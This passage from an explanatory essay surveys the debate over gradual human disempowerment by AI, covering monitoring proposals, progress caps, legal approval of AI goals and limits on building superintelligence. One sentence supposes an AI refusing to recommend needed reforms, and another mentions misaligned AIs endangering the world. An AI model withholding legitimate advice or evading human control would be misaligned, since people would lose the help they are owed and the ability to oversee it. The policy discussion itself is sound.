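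Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that the process would go so far. If everyone had a capable AI that was loyal to them, they could ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This would help only if people asked and the AI would tell them. An AI trained never to help anyone destabilise a government might refuse to recommend the drastic reforms that were needed. Poor people might also have worse advisers than the companies they dealt with.

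No experiment can settle the idea, because it is a forecast about whole societies, but some signs of it can be measured. An agency could count how often officials overrule its AI, and practise working without it for a week each year. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated.

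### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz dislikes handoverism, but he argued on December 4 that most of its opponents have nothing better to offer. He thinks every other arrangement he has seen for a world with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He concluded that "The Plan is No Plan." In his view, the companies know that people do not want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope to work something out later.

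The main alternatives do have serious problems. If one government or company controlled superintelligence, people would still be in charge, but only a few of them. If everyone had their own AI, those who let it act without waiting for approval would tend to beat those who did not. Parekh prefers this arrangement, with billions of AIs working for eight billion people, but having that many AIs would not by itself remove the pressure to delegate. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but organisations keep handing more over to AI because doing so has made them successful.

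In a more detailed reply, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using monitoring to keep people in control, and keeping aligned AIs far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent for its type but notes that the plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed have the same weakness, because nobody has set them yet.

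People maintain many arrangements that competition would otherwise destroy, so instability is not a decisive objection. For example, a factory could cut costs by employing children, but laws stop it. A law could likewise require elected officials to approve every change in an AI's goals. It would probably work within one country, at least while officials still understood what they were approving. It would be much harder to enforce between rival armies, because an inspector can see that a general signed an order but not whether the general made the decision.

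Mowshowitz's alternative is unstable too, since any country that secretly built superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage over those that refrained. But inspectors can look for a banned project by searching for large data centres, which are much easier to detect than a general who accepts an AI's decisions without thinking them through. A verified limit on building superintelligence therefore looks more stable for rival powers than a promise to build it but keep making the decisions themselves.
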